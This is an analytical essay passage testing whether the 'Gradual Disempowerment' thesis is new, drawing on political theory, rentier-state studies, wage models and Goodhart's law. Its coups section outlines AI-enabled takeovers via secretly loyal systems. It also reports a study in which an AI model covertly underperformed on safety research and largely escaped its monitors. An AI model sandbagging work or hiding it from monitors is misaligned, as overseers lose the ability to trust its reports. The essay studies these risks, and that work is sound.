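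Some of what the model leaves out matters for the argument. The ceiling cY assumes that everyone withdraws together. One worker among a million has almost nothing to withhold, so actual concessions can be far lower than the ceiling. They can also be higher, because managers have consciences and laws bind them even when the threat of lost output doesn't.

The value of c can be high even when people do only a small share of the tasks. A few hundred signallers can stop a railway, and if AI did 95% of the work in an economy but could not run at all without the other 5%, c would be close to 1. Dependence on people could therefore stay high for a long time and then fall abruptly when AI takes over the last essential tasks. This fits the wage model that Kulveit and colleagues sketch, in which pay rises before it collapses. Shortly before the fall, a small group of essential workers could hold most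 of people's remaining leverage. For c to reach 0.05 across a whole society, AI would have to do nearly everything, including physical work. That is a much stronger assumption than AI doing most office jobs.

If people can also destroy a further share d of output by blocking roads or occupying buildings, the ceiling rises to roughly (c + d)Y. Wiblin raised this as a difficulty for Duvenaud, since people without jobs would have more time than ever to protest, and AI to help them organise. Duvenaud agreed, and said this was why he expected governments to crack down. He argued that today's level of civil disobedience is tolerable because most people have jobs and can't spend all day in the road. If 30% or 40% of the population could, he thinks a state that let them would collapse. A government can reduce d by locking its citizens indoors, but it then loses the output of their work, and that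 loss is small only once c is small.

### La Boétie, Hume and Arendt on obedience

Political writers understood centuries ago that rulers depend on the people they rule. Étienne de La Boétie was a French law student when he wrote *The Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, probably around 1552. He observed that a tyrant has only two eyes, two hands and one body, so he needs his subjects' eyes to spy on them and their arms to beat them. La Boétie concluded that they could bring him down without attacking him, simply by refusing to serve.

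La Boétie was explaining why people put up with tyrants, so he did not think that being needed protected them. In the terms of the toy example, he described a society in which c is close to 1 and the concessions are close to nothing, because people never withdraw their cooperation together. Later in the essay he explains how a ruler keeps them from doing so. Five or six favourites share in the plunder, six hundred people profit under them, and those six hundred keep six thousand more in posts in the provinces and the treasury. Beyond them, hundreds of thousands have some small stake in the arrangement. The tyrant has to satisfy only the people near the top of this chain, and they manage the rest for him.

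Two centuries later, David Hume made a similar argument in *Of the First Principles of Government*. He reasoned that the governed always have force on their side because they outnumber their rulers, so governments rest on opinion alone. The sultan of Egypt might drive his ordinary subjects "like brute beasts", but he had to lead his guards, the mamluks, like men, by their opinion. He could not rule by fear alone, because a single man's bodily strength "can reach but a small way".

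Both writers explain why rulers depend on people, which is half of the mechanism, but neither considers a ruler who could watch and coerce his subjects without human help. Reading gradual disempowerment into La Boétie's question about where the tyrant gets his eyes would be adumbrationism, even though a modern reader will probably think of cameras.

They also complicate the argument of Kulveit and colleagues. If a ruler needs only his guards and a few thousand officials, then through much of history most people got little protection from being needed. Any such protection they have now presumably comes from a more recent kind of state and economy, which needs the skilled and fairly willing work of millions. It therefore matters which jobs AI replaces first. If it replaces soldiers and police first, people would still do the other work, but the government could force them to, at least where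 the work is easy to supervise. If it replaces the other workers first, the soldiers would still come from the families who had lost their jobs, and a government would have to consider that before giving the soldiers orders.

Arendt distinguishes power, which exists when people act together, from violence, which needs only weapons. She argues that weapons are useless once nobody obeys the order to fire them, so even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers who are willing to work for him. Even slaveholders, whom their slaves always outnumbered, relied more on their own organised solidarity than on better weapons. In her view, only robot soldiers, which would "eliminate the human factor completely", could let one man with a push button destroy whomever he pleased, and so reverse power's advantage over violence.

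She described both the mechanism and its main consequence in 1969, in a single sentence that follows from a theory she sets out over many pages. She also took the prospect seriously. Earlier in the essay she quotes a forecast that robot soldiers would make human ones "completely obsolete" within a very few years. The forecast was badly wrong about the date, which is a reason for some caution about present forecasts.

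Arendt's readers had connected the passage with new technology long before 2025. In the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), Roger Berkowitz argued that even the loneliest tyrant depends on people who will do his bidding, and that drones threaten this dependence. He considered the objection that somebody must still build, program and maintain the drones. He replied that a programmer or an electrician can justify that work far more easily than a secret policeman can justify arresting and killing dissenters. His point also holds for the toy example, since the tyrant might need almost as many people as before, but these people would be much less likely to refuse. By 2022, in *Artificial Intelligence and Total Domination*, Berkowitz was applying the robot-soldiers passage directly to AI and authoritarian governments.

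Critics who make the redundancy charge are right about soldiers and police, because Arendt already had the idea and her interpreters had updated it. But she did not extend it to taxes or wages, and she pictured a sudden act by one man, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a slow process that nobody needs to intend.

### Marx, Butler and "Inhuman Power" on work

Economists wondered early what would happen if employers stopped needing workers. In an 1821 letter, David Ricardo wrote that if machinery could do all the work that labour did, there would be no demand for labour, and only people who owned a machine or could afford to hire one would be able to consume anything. The Swiss economist Sismondi, mocking Ricardo's indifference to how many people a country employed, pictured the king of England alone on his island, turning a crank while automata did all the nation's work. Neither man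 expected this to happen. But Ricardo's remark is hard to call a faint hint, because it covers the economic mechanism from the loss of demand for labour to the loss of any claim on output.

Karl Marx explained in more detail how this might happen. In notes from 1858, now known as the "Fragment on Machines" and first published in 1939 as part of the *Grundrisse*, he described a factory as an automatic system in which the workers are only the conscious links. As science and machinery advance, he wrote, the worker steps to the side of production and watches over and regulates it. Wealth comes to depend less on hours of labour than on society's general knowledge.

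Marx's conclusion was nearly the opposite of the one that worries safety researchers. He thought capitalism undermines itself by reducing labour to a minimum while still measuring wealth by labour time. He expected that once direct labour stopped being the main source of wealth, production for exchange would break down and people would have time to develop themselves freely. He did see that machines weaken workers in the meantime by reducing their bargaining power in strikes. In *Capital*, he wrote that one could compile a whole history of the inventions made since 1830 to give employers weapons against workers' revolts. But Marx held that only human labour creates new value, so his theory had no place for an economy in which employers did without workers altogether and still made profits.

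Samuel Butler was an English writer farming sheep in New Zealand when a Christchurch newspaper printed his letter "Darwin among the Machines" in 1863. The letter argued that machines were evolving much faster than animals and would in time become people's masters. Butler expected them to be kind masters because they would depend on people. People treat horses and cattle fairly well because they need them, he wrote, and machines would need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. He granted that machines might eventually reproduce without people, but thought the prospect very remote. Butler thus clearly states the protective half of the mechanism and notices how it could fail, but he thought the failure too distant to work out what would follow. His example of horses later weakened his case, because their numbers collapsed in the following century, when engines replaced them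 on farms and roads.

The closest match on the economic side is *Inhuman Power* (2019), in which the Marxist scholars Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff reopened a question Marx had treated as closed, whether machines can create value. Many Marxists hold that machines can only pass on the value people put into them. The three argued that a machine with a human worker's general abilities could create value as a worker does, and that capitalism could then, in principle, continue without human beings. They described both the mechanism and its most extreme consequence, and explicitly named AI as the cause, more than five years before "Gradual Disempowerment". A reader who rejects Marx's theory of value will find much of the reasoning unpersuasive, but the conclusion does not depend on that theory, since Ricardo reached most of the same conclusion without it.

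Arendt wrote about a ruler who needs no soldiers, and *Inhuman Power* is mainly about an economy that needs no workers. Kulveit and colleagues add something by considering the two together. In the past, a group that lost its usefulness in one place usually kept it in another. Employers could do without the weavers, but the state still wanted their taxes and their sons for the army, and later their votes, so it had some reason to make employers share the gains. If AI replaces people in the economy and the state at about the same time, they lose that protection too. Critch and Russell's scenario of automated companies trading with one another does not include the replacement of people in the state, since it concerns companies.

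### Coups, and machines that refuse

An institution that no longer needs most people may still have an owner. If AI systems do as they are told, the few people who instruct them might gain the power that everyone else loses. This is one reason some readers find "Gradual Disempowerment" less convincing than its premise. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique, compares the threat with those from power-seeking AI systems and AI-enabled coups. It finds the argument about the economy unconvincing as stated. It is more favourable to a version in which AI systems are moderately misaligned but don't seek power, which it treats as a distinct and perhaps plausible risk.

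Seizing a country has always required the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse or talk. *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar in April 2025, argues that advanced AI could replace those people, and describes how this might happen. A head of state could staff the army and civil service with AI systems loyal to him personally. A developer could build secret loyalties into systems that others then deploy. Or a few people at a leading AI company could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan and carry out a takeover.

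The argument about coups shares its premise with gradual disempowerment but describes a different kind of risk. A coup is misuse, because someone carries it out and stopping that person would stop it. It also resembles Arendt's man with the push button much more closely than anything in "Gradual Disempowerment" does. Arendt therefore most clearly anticipated the safety researchers on coups, the danger that has least to do with structure.

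Arendt did not consider that robot soldiers might disobey. Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors proposed in *Law-Following AI*, also from 2025, that developers should design AI agents, especially those that work for governments, to refuse illegal orders. They call agents that are loyal to their employers and disregard the law "AI henchmen". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted a similar idea in the constitution it published for them in January 2026. The company explains that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed many soldiers, officials and employees. It wants Claude to refuse to help with such seizures, even on Anthropic's own orders, and so serve as the check that those people used to provide.

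This is a practical proposal that Arendt's theory does not contain, and it follows directly from taking the human bottleneck seriously. But it has weaknesses that relying on human soldiers does not. Suppose each of a thousand soldiers has an independent 5% chance of refusing to fire. Their commander should expect about fifty refusals and has to worry that they will spread. A thousand copies of one AI model may all refuse or all obey, and the commander can find out which by testing one copy beforehand. If it refuses, he can have engineers retrain the model or buy another. Anthropic, for instance, says that its constitution applies to its general models but not to some models it trains for specialised purposes.

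Refusing illegal orders also does little to prevent gradual disempowerment, because most of it would be legal. A company can legally replace its staff with AI, and a ministry can legally let AI assess benefit claims. A government that wants law-following machines to obey it can often change the law first.

There is already some evidence that machines can withhold effort without anyone having planned it. In November 2026 OpenAI reported, in "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks", that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as research on making models more capable. OpenAI associated the drop with the model's ethical doubts about the work but did not find the exact cause, and its monitors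 mostly missed the behaviour.

A gap of six percentage points on coding tasks is far from a mutiny, but it counts against the assumption that an institution gets perfect obedience by replacing people with AI. Whoever runs an institution on such systems would still depend on cooperation that can fail, and c in the toy example would have to include the machines' cooperation as well as people's. But ordinary people gain no bargaining power when an AI system holds back in this way. De Gaulle's generals could ask for concessions, and soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd may have relatives in it. GPT-6 Astra held back on research meant to make AI safer, and nobody outside the company had any say in when it did so.

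## Evidence that institutions serve people because they depend on them

The claim that being needed protects people is a claim about history, and social scientists were testing versions of it decades before AI safety researchers took it up. It could be wrong. Rulers might have made concessions for other reasons, such as religious conviction or fear of revolution, or they might have mistreated people even when they needed them badly.

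### War, taxes and the vote

Kulveit and colleagues take their history of the state largely from the American sociologist Charles Tilly. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), Tilly argues that European rulers fought one another constantly and that war kept getting more expensive. Rulers' old sources of money, such as rents from royal land and the sale of offices, no longer covered the cost, so they had to tax their subjects widely and systematically. Subjects evaded, stalled and rebelled, and rulers made concessions, including a say in government, to win their cooperation. On this account, the responsive state was largely unplanned and grew out of a long series of disputes over who would pay for wars.

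Other scholars dispute parts of this. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* argues that leaders extract as much revenue as they can regardless of what foreign rivals do, so war explains less of what they collect. The bargain may also be less general than the European cases suggest. John Waterbury, a specialist on the Middle East, found little evidence that taxation there had led people to demand that governments account for their spending. Heavy taxes set off revolts, especially in the countryside, but these did not turn into pressure for democracy.

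Another problem with historical cases is that rulers never chose at random whom to tax. Weigel, in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, avoided this by studying Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo where most people had never paid a formal tax. In 2016 the provincial government sent collectors door to door to raise a property tax, covering the city's 356 neighbourhoods in random order. In the neighbourhoods they visited, 11.6% of owners paid, compared with 0.1% elsewhere. Residents of the taxed neighbourhoods were also about five percentage points more likely to attend a town hall meeting or hand in a written evaluation of the government, an increase of 31%. Taking part cost the average participant roughly a day's household income.

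People who had paid the tax were no more likely to take part than people who had not. Residents whom the collectors had registered but who had not yet paid were more likely to take part, which looks like bargaining. One person complained that erosion threatened the neighbourhood while the government did nothing, and asked, "so why should we pay?"

This is good evidence for half of Tilly's mechanism, that people demand more from a government when it asks them for money. But Weigel measured what residents asked for, not whether the province gave them any of it.

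In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), the political scientist Margaret Levi explained why a government might make concessions to taxpayers. She called most tax-paying "quasi-voluntary" because people choose to pay, although the state would punish them if it caught them evading. They keep paying only while they believe that the government is keeping its promises and that other people are paying too. In Levi's theory, rulers always want more revenue, but their bargaining power and the cost of monitoring and enforcement limit what they can get, so concessions can be cheaper than auditing every household. If AI made those audits almost free, her theory as it stands would predict fewer concessions.

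Armies may have worked the same way. Max Weber described what amounts to implicit alignment when he told his students in Munich in about 1920 that democratisation had a military basis everywhere. He argued that once disciplined infantry won battles, communities needed the cooperation of men outside the aristocracy, so they had to give them weapons and, with the weapons, political power.

The history of conscription and voting gives some support to the idea that states serve people because they depend on them, but the cases are mixed. Sweden introduced general conscription in 1901, campaigners demanded "one man, one rifle, one vote", and nearly all men had the vote by the end of the decade. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men of that age to fight in Vietnam. But New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without wanting them as soldiers. Prussia had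 conscripted men since 1814 and certainly needed them, but most got very little in return. From 1849 until 1918, it weighted their votes by how much tax they paid.

### Schools that taught obedience

Kulveit and colleagues list universal public education among the things that states provided because they depended on their citizens, citing the political scientist Agustina Paglayan. But in *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022), Paglayan gives a much less comforting account than this citation suggests. She argues that elites turned to mass schooling after outbreaks of mass violence frightened them. They doubted that repression or concessions alone would keep order, and wanted schools to teach obedience so that the next generation would not rebel. In both Europe and Latin America, most children were already in primary school before democracy arrived, so politicians could hardly have built the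 schools to win the votes of the poor.

*Is Education Always a Form of Dominance?* (Matus 2025), a review of her later book, mentions democratisation, industrialisation and military rivalry as more optimistic explanations for the same schools. Education Next's *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools* points out that the United States fits her theory poorly. Almost all white American men could already vote when the common school movement began in the 1830s, and the Civil War did not prompt the kind of school-building by the state that internal conflicts did elsewhere.

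If Paglayan is right, rulers still depended on people, because a ruler who didn't need their obedience would not have paid teachers to instil it. But this dependence did not make the state serve them. A government that needs cooperation can win it with concessions, or it can train people to cooperate with fewer concessions. Kulveit and colleagues might point to South Korea and Taiwan, where they say the need to invest in education under autocratic rule helped bring about democracy two generations later. Even there, the benefit came late, and the rulers who paid for the schools had not intended it.

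### Governments that live on oil

The closest thing to a natural experiment is the rentier state, because oil lets a government do without its citizens' taxes while much else stays the same. The economist Hossein Mahdavy gave the term its modern meaning in a 1970 essay on Iran, defining rentier states by the large payments they receive from foreign individuals, companies or governments. Most of the essay was about industry, but he ended by observing that such a government could expand without taxing anyone, so it was independent of its citizens and better able to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents.

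Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the idea in *The Rentier State* (1987). Luciani distinguished states that rely on handing out money from states that rely on collecting it. Beblawi added the condition that "only a few are engaged in the generation of this rent", while most people distribute or spend it. His condition describes the economy of gradual disempowerment fairly well, with the profits of AI companies in place of oil money. However, oil money comes from abroad, and much of the AI money would not.

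Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, separated three ways in which oil could protect an authoritarian government:

- The rentier effect works through the budget. Low taxes and generous patronage leave people with less reason to demand a say, and the government can pay to prevent independent groups from forming.
- The repression effect works through the police and army, which an oil-rich government can afford to expand.
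- The modernisation effect works through society. Oil creates wealth without the schooling and specialised jobs that make people better at organising and harder to replace.

Ross then tested the link on data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries whose fuel exports made up a larger share of GDP tended to be less democratic five years later, after allowing for their income, Muslim population, membership of the OECD group of rich countries and how democratic they already were. Each extra ten percentage points of GDP went with a score about a third of a point lower on a ten-point scale. Nigeria's fuel exports came to 45% of its GDP, which corresponds to a score roughly 1.6 points lower. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect. But Ross reports in a footnote that the result lost its statistical significance when he used fixed effects, a method that compares each country only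 with itself over time.

That weakness matters because Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, and researchers who compare the two may attribute the effects of those other differences to oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made this their main objection in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), and followed countries through time using data going back to 1800. Of 53 countries that relied on natural resources, eight appeared to have become less democratic because of them, 19 appeared to have become more democratic, and 26 showed no clear pattern. In their main regression, on 163 countries, higher oil income was associated with more democracy.

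Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that Haber and Menaldo were right only up to the 1970s. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and for decades afterwards foreign companies kept most of the profit. Then governments nationalised the industry. By one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Rentier theory is about money the state controls, so the effect ought to appear then. Between 1940 and 1980 oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980 the other countries did so at more than twice the producers' rate, and at five times the rate of countries producing over $500 worth of oil per person.

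Andersen and Ross also objected to judging oil's effect without comparing oil states to countries without oil. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, which Haber and Menaldo counted against the theory, but countries without oil moved much further toward democracy.

The timing is the most persuasive part of this reply. The recipient of the oil money changed across the oil-producing world in the 1970s, while religion and colonial history did not suddenly change. Andersen and Ross admit that they cannot prove nationalisation was the cause. The effects they found are also modest. A large rise in oil income, of about $2,600 per person, lowered a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years, or by 4.7 points if the break is dated to 1984 instead of 1980. Among authoritarian oil producers after 1984, oil explained perhaps 4.5% of the variation in those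 scores.

Most later studies agree that oil harms democracy. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, cites a meta-analysis of 29 studies, with 246 estimates, which found that oil had a negative and robust effect on democracy. He also argues against the reverse explanation, that bad governments pump more oil. Companies avoid investing in badly governed countries, so those countries tend to find and extract less. The studies agree mainly that oil helps dictatorships survive. They conflict on whether it weakens existing democracies, and some find that it makes them more stable.

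Smith and Waldner are more sceptical. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, they argue that the curse is overwhelmingly a feature of the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that the evidence for it disappears once they correct for the survival of a few tiny oil principalities. Oil producers in Latin America, including Mexico, became democratic, as did Indonesia. If Smith and Waldner are right, political scientists have wrongly generalised from the history of one region, and safety researchers have repeated the error.

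A study within a single country avoids some of these difficulties. Martínez (2016), in *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance*, compared two sources of revenue for Colombian municipalities between 2005 and 2011. Property tax revenue jumped whenever a national agency revalued a town's buildings, on a schedule the town had little influence over. Oil royalties rose and fell with the world price. An extra peso of property tax did at least ten times as much for schooling, health insurance and water quality as an extra peso of royalties, even though the law reserved the royalties for those services. Higher royalties also made investigators more likely to prosecute the mayor and remove him or her from office.

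This supports the dependence argument better than anything in the cross-country literature, because both kinds of revenue went to the same sort of local government under the same national laws. But it concerns small towns with elected mayors, and the result may occur because voters watch their own money more closely. If so, a government might still serve people it did not tax if they had another reason to pay attention.

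### Oil states that treat their citizens well

Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, names Botswana and Norway as the resource-rich successes that any theory has to explain. Norway's fuel exports came to 13% of GDP in the mid-1990s, a larger share than Iran's in 1983. Norway had an established parliamentary democracy before it found oil in 1969, and Botswana was already holding elections when prospectors found its first big diamond deposit in 1967. These cases suggest that good institutions can outlast the need that produced them, which would be encouraging for rich democracies facing AI.

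But Norway is weak evidence for it. Norwegians still pay high taxes and do nearly all the work of running the country, so their government never stopped depending on them. Botswana is better evidence, because its exports of minerals other than fuel came to 35% of GDP, the highest share on Ross's list, and mining employs few people. In 2024 its voters removed the party that had governed since independence, which left office peacefully.

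The Gulf monarchies are harder for the theory to explain, because the state hardly needs its citizens, who live well, while the foreign workers it cannot do without often live badly. Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates collect little or no income tax, and their citizens get free schooling, cheap health care and comfortable government jobs. Foreigners do most of the work. They make up close to nine-tenths of the population of Qatar and the Emirates, and both economies would stop within days if they left, yet they have few rights and almost no political voice.

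Dependence theory can explain some of this. An individual labourer is easy to replace from abroad, and a foreigner who organises a strike risks deportation, so workers cannot easily withdraw their labour together. Citizens are harder to expel and could threaten the ruling family. But on this account, citizens are protected by their ability to threaten their rulers, along with family ties and religion, rather than by the economic need that Kulveit and colleagues emphasise most. AI might weaken that ability too, but the oil states offer no evidence about this because they still rely on human police.

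Even an oil government still needs a lot of human help. In the autumn of 1978 the Shah of Iran had enormous oil revenues and a large, well-equipped army. Then the oil workers went on strike and exports stopped, many soldiers deserted, and he left the country in January 1979. Smith and Waldner quote the sociologist Theda Skocpol's explanation that he did not rule through any independent social class. He could do without Iranians' taxes, but he still needed them for almost everything else. So even the purest rentier states only show what happens when a government stops depending on its people for taxes.

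### Competition between states

If war made rulers depend on their subjects, competition might also end that dependence. Morgan MacInnes and co-authors develop this idea in *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024), which examines how competitive pressure and technology together affect the internal structure of states. On their reasoning, inclusive government spread at least partly because it made states stronger when strength came from large numbers of willing workers and soldiers. It would lose that advantage if strength came from data centres instead.

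The competitive part has some historical support. *Technological Change and the International System* examines how states have adopted technology over the past two hundred years and finds that they do so faster when power is spread among more rivals. A government that feared its neighbours would therefore have trouble keeping people in jobs that machines did better, even if it wanted to. Competition adds a motive that rentier theory lacks. An oil state becomes independent of its citizens because it happens to have oil, but every state in a competitive system would have a reason to become independent of its own citizens through AI.

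### Economies that could run without workers

Economists have started to model how wages change as machines take over more tasks. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh treat work as a set of tasks of varying complexity and assume that machines gradually become able to do harder ones. In their model, wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to the building of machines.

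Suppose a product requires ten tasks, each taking an hour, and machines can do five of them. People must do the other five, so 100 hours of human labour yield 20 products. If machines can do nine of the tasks, and there are enough machines, the same 100 hours yield 100 products. Human work is still scarce, and each hour of it now yields five times as much output, so wages can rise a long way. Once machines can do the tenth task too, nobody will pay a person more than it costs to run a machine for the same job. Wages may fall earlier if automation moves faster than companies can build machines, because displaced workers then crowd into the remaining tasks.

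In one of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, machines can do everything within twenty years, and wages rise before they collapse. In another, it takes five years and wages collapse sooner. But if some human tasks always remain too complex for machines, wages can rise forever. We cannot tell from the model which scenario is correct.

Pascual Restrepo of Yale reaches a milder result for wages in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). He assumes that computers can eventually do all economically valuable work, and separates the tasks that are essential for growth from those that are not. Computers take over all the essential tasks, and people may keep some of the others. Wages settle at the cost of the computing power that would replace the worker, which need not be low, while labour's share of income falls towards zero. As the title suggests, the economy no longer depends on workers. It would barely be affected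 if half of them stayed at home, whereas today it would collapse.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford are more cautious about the speed. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), they fit a model to the history of American automation and find that growth accelerates very slowly, with output only 4% higher by 2040 than it would otherwise be, because the tasks people still do limit the gains from automating the others. That would keep people necessary for decades if AI spreads through the economy as earlier machines did, an assumption that Kulveit and colleagues reject.

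None of these models specifies who would own the machines. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. It concludes that this would greatly concentrate economic power among a few people, but humanity as a whole would lose none. The oil states fit this account better than they fit the original thesis. Oil revenue freed the ruling families from dependence on their subjects, but those families kept control of the state.

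The figures show little sign of any of this yet. The fall in labour's share of American income is a poor guide, because employers can pay workers a smaller share without needing them any less, for instance when unions have weakened.

Studies of AI's direct effect on jobs have had different results. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. They found no significant effect of chatbots on pay or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Erik Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues, using American payroll records, reported in August 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady. Both results could be true, since a company can stop hiring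 beginners without cutting anybody's pay. Both studies cover AI systems from 2025 and earlier, which could do much less unsupervised work than today's.

### A dilemma for the claim of novelty

Safety researchers are in an awkward position. If there is strong evidence that institutions serve people because they depend on them, Tilly, Levi, Mahdavy and Beblawi had already worked out what happens when a government stops needing its people, and AI is only a new way for it to happen. If the evidence is weak, the researchers owe less to their predecessors, but there is also less to fear, because AI would be removing something that had never protected people much.

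The evidence that governments serve people because they depend on their taxes is strong enough that most of the credit for the idea belongs to the older writers. Colombian towns spent their own taxes far better than their oil money, and oil helped dictators stay in power once they controlled the revenue. The evidence is too weak to show that dependence is the main reason established democracies stay responsive. Being needed can also do very little for people who cannot act together, as with migrant workers in the Gulf.

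Safety researchers can reply that AI could remove every kind of dependence at once, but this extrapolates from the evidence. The oil studies measure what happens when a state loses one kind of dependence and keeps the others, and they find a modest effect that varies widely by region. Losing every kind at once might be far worse than the separate effects added together. Rentier-state research gives a reason to take that possibility seriously, but no way to estimate how large the effect would be.

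## The reply that AI can optimize beyond human limits

An institution could become more dangerous to people, even while it still needs them, by getting better at what it already does. The fourth step of Kulveit and colleagues' argument is that where a system rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. Optimizing here means searching many possible actions for the one that scores highest on some measure, such as profit. Critics answer that corporations have been doing this for centuries. Safety researchers reply that corporations can optimize only about as well as people can, a limit that doesn't apply to AI.

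### Corporations as slow AI

The comparison between corporations and AI is older than the current worry about either. Kuipers (2012), a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, thought the risk of a robot takeover very small, but wrote that few people recognise corporations as artificial agents already living among us. A 2013 blog post, Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*, starts from a thought experiment in which people reward an AI by pressing a button, and it eventually kills them to have the button pressed faster. The blogger responded that we already have one of those. Perhaps the pursuit of profit stayed close to human benefit for a long time, though never identical to it, and has now moved away from it. People inside the safety community drew the same parallel. *The UFAI among us* (the letters stand for "unfriendly AI") adds that corporations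 are rather poorly designed as minds, because they pass information down a hierarchy well but up it badly.

The best-known version comes from the science fiction writer Charles Stross, who called corporations very old, very slow AIs in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk he gave to a hackers' congress in Leipzig in December 2017. Whether they make cars or sell life insurance, companies share the implicit goal of revenue, because a company without revenue goes bust or a bigger one takes it over. A company usually earns its revenue by doing what it claims to do, but sometimes it is easier to change its surroundings, for instance by lobbying for roads. Stross held the car industry, together with oil, road building and accident insurance, responsible for about 1.25 million road deaths a year. Boing Boing's *llcs are slow ais* (2017) grouped him with Chiang, because both saw the billionaires'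 fear of AI as projection.

Stross was more careful than the slogan suggests. He credited regulators with seat belts and crumple zones, and noted that real companies have several goals at once, including the current boss's own. He also granted that the law would cope even worse with "true AIs", which change too fast for it. He observed that companies relied entirely on human employees for their first century and a half, but now keep each person only while software can't do the job more efficiently. He at least hinted at the idea of gradual disempowerment seven years early, though he did not work out how it would affect people's bargaining power.

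### What a company cannot think of

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three ways of exceeding human ability, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarizes. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together and is best at jobs that can be divided into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice can't do at all, even if it is no faster than they are.

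AISafety.info, a website that answers common questions about AI safety, applies this division to corporations and finds that they come close only to the collective kind. A company can design a smartphone or run thousands of coffee shops at once. But no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists probably could not have invented general relativity, as Einstein did.

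Robert Miles, who makes explanatory videos about AI safety, uses a toy model to explain why adding people helps so little. In it, one person's ideas average 100 points in quality, with a standard deviation of 20, and a company always picks the best idea its staff produce. The best idea averages about 131 points with ten people and about 165 with a thousand. Increasing the staff to a million adds only 32 more. The company's ideas are excellent, but a human could have had any of them. Real gains would be smaller still, because colleagues tend to think alike and somebody has to recognise the best idea.

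Miles illustrates the recognition problem with a move that Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo made in 2016 against the Go champion Lee Sedol. A commentator thought the move, AlphaGo's 37th, was a mistake, but it more or less won the game. A company of human Go players would have rejected it even if somebody had suggested it. In business, people also have to carry out the idea, and any of them may refuse.

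Yudkowsky's answer, in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, relies on the same distinction between kinds of task. Boeing's best airliner is far better than anything one Boeing engineer could design. But if Microsoft had entered a Go tournament in 2010, it could have done little more than send its strongest player, and Garry Kasparov once beat a large crowd who chose their moves together over the internet. Yudkowsky thinks business strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design. Outsiders can often see a better plan than the company's own, and companies often seem strategically dumber than their chief executives.

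He also thinks that companies pursue their goals half-heartedly. Executives worry about going to prison, and some are lazy even when they face competition. Tobacco companies behaved terribly, but the people who ran them would have balked at being turned into paperclips. On this view, these human limits protect us, though nobody designed them to, and we would lose that protection if AI replaced the people running companies.

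The claim that a firm cannot have a thought beyond its members needs some qualification. One reader of the AISafety.info article objected that a clever enough organisation might combine many ordinary minds into a greater one, in depth as well as breadth. The classification of the finite simple groups offers some support. About a hundred mathematicians worked on it over several decades, in hundreds of papers, and probably nobody has read the whole proof. So people can together produce an argument that none of them holds in their head. But somebody did understand each part, so a weaker version of the limit that Miles and Yudkowsky have in mind still applies.

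An agent also does not have to be brilliant to do damage. A company can get people addicted to cigarettes with ordinary ideas. The reply therefore depends on the further premise that pursuing a flawed goal more skilfully makes the results worse.

### When a better search gives a worse result

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A small calculation shows why the law doesn't settle the question, although people who worry about powerful AI often cite it as though it did.

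Suppose a ministry compares *n* plans for improving hospitals. Each plan has a true value *V*, which the ministry cannot see, so it picks the plan with the highest score *U* = *V* + *X*, where *X* is error. Let *V* and *X* be independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, so the winning score averages √2 × *m*, where *m* is the expected largest of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. Value and error contribute equally to the winning score on average, so the winner's true value averages half that score, or *m*/√2.

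For ten plans *m* is 1.54, so the winner's true value averages 1.09. For a million plans *m* is 4.86 and the true value averages 3.44. With a perfect score, the ministry would have picked a plan worth 4.86, so the error leads it to a worse plan, but looking at more plans always helps.

If only the error changes, and it now exceeds any number *x* above 1 with probability 1/*x*², then one plan in a hundred has an error above 10 and one in ten thousand has an error above 100. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed because extreme values, though rare, are far more common than under a normal distribution, which is light-tailed.

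| Plans compared | Winner's expected true value, normal error | Winner's expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 0.003 |

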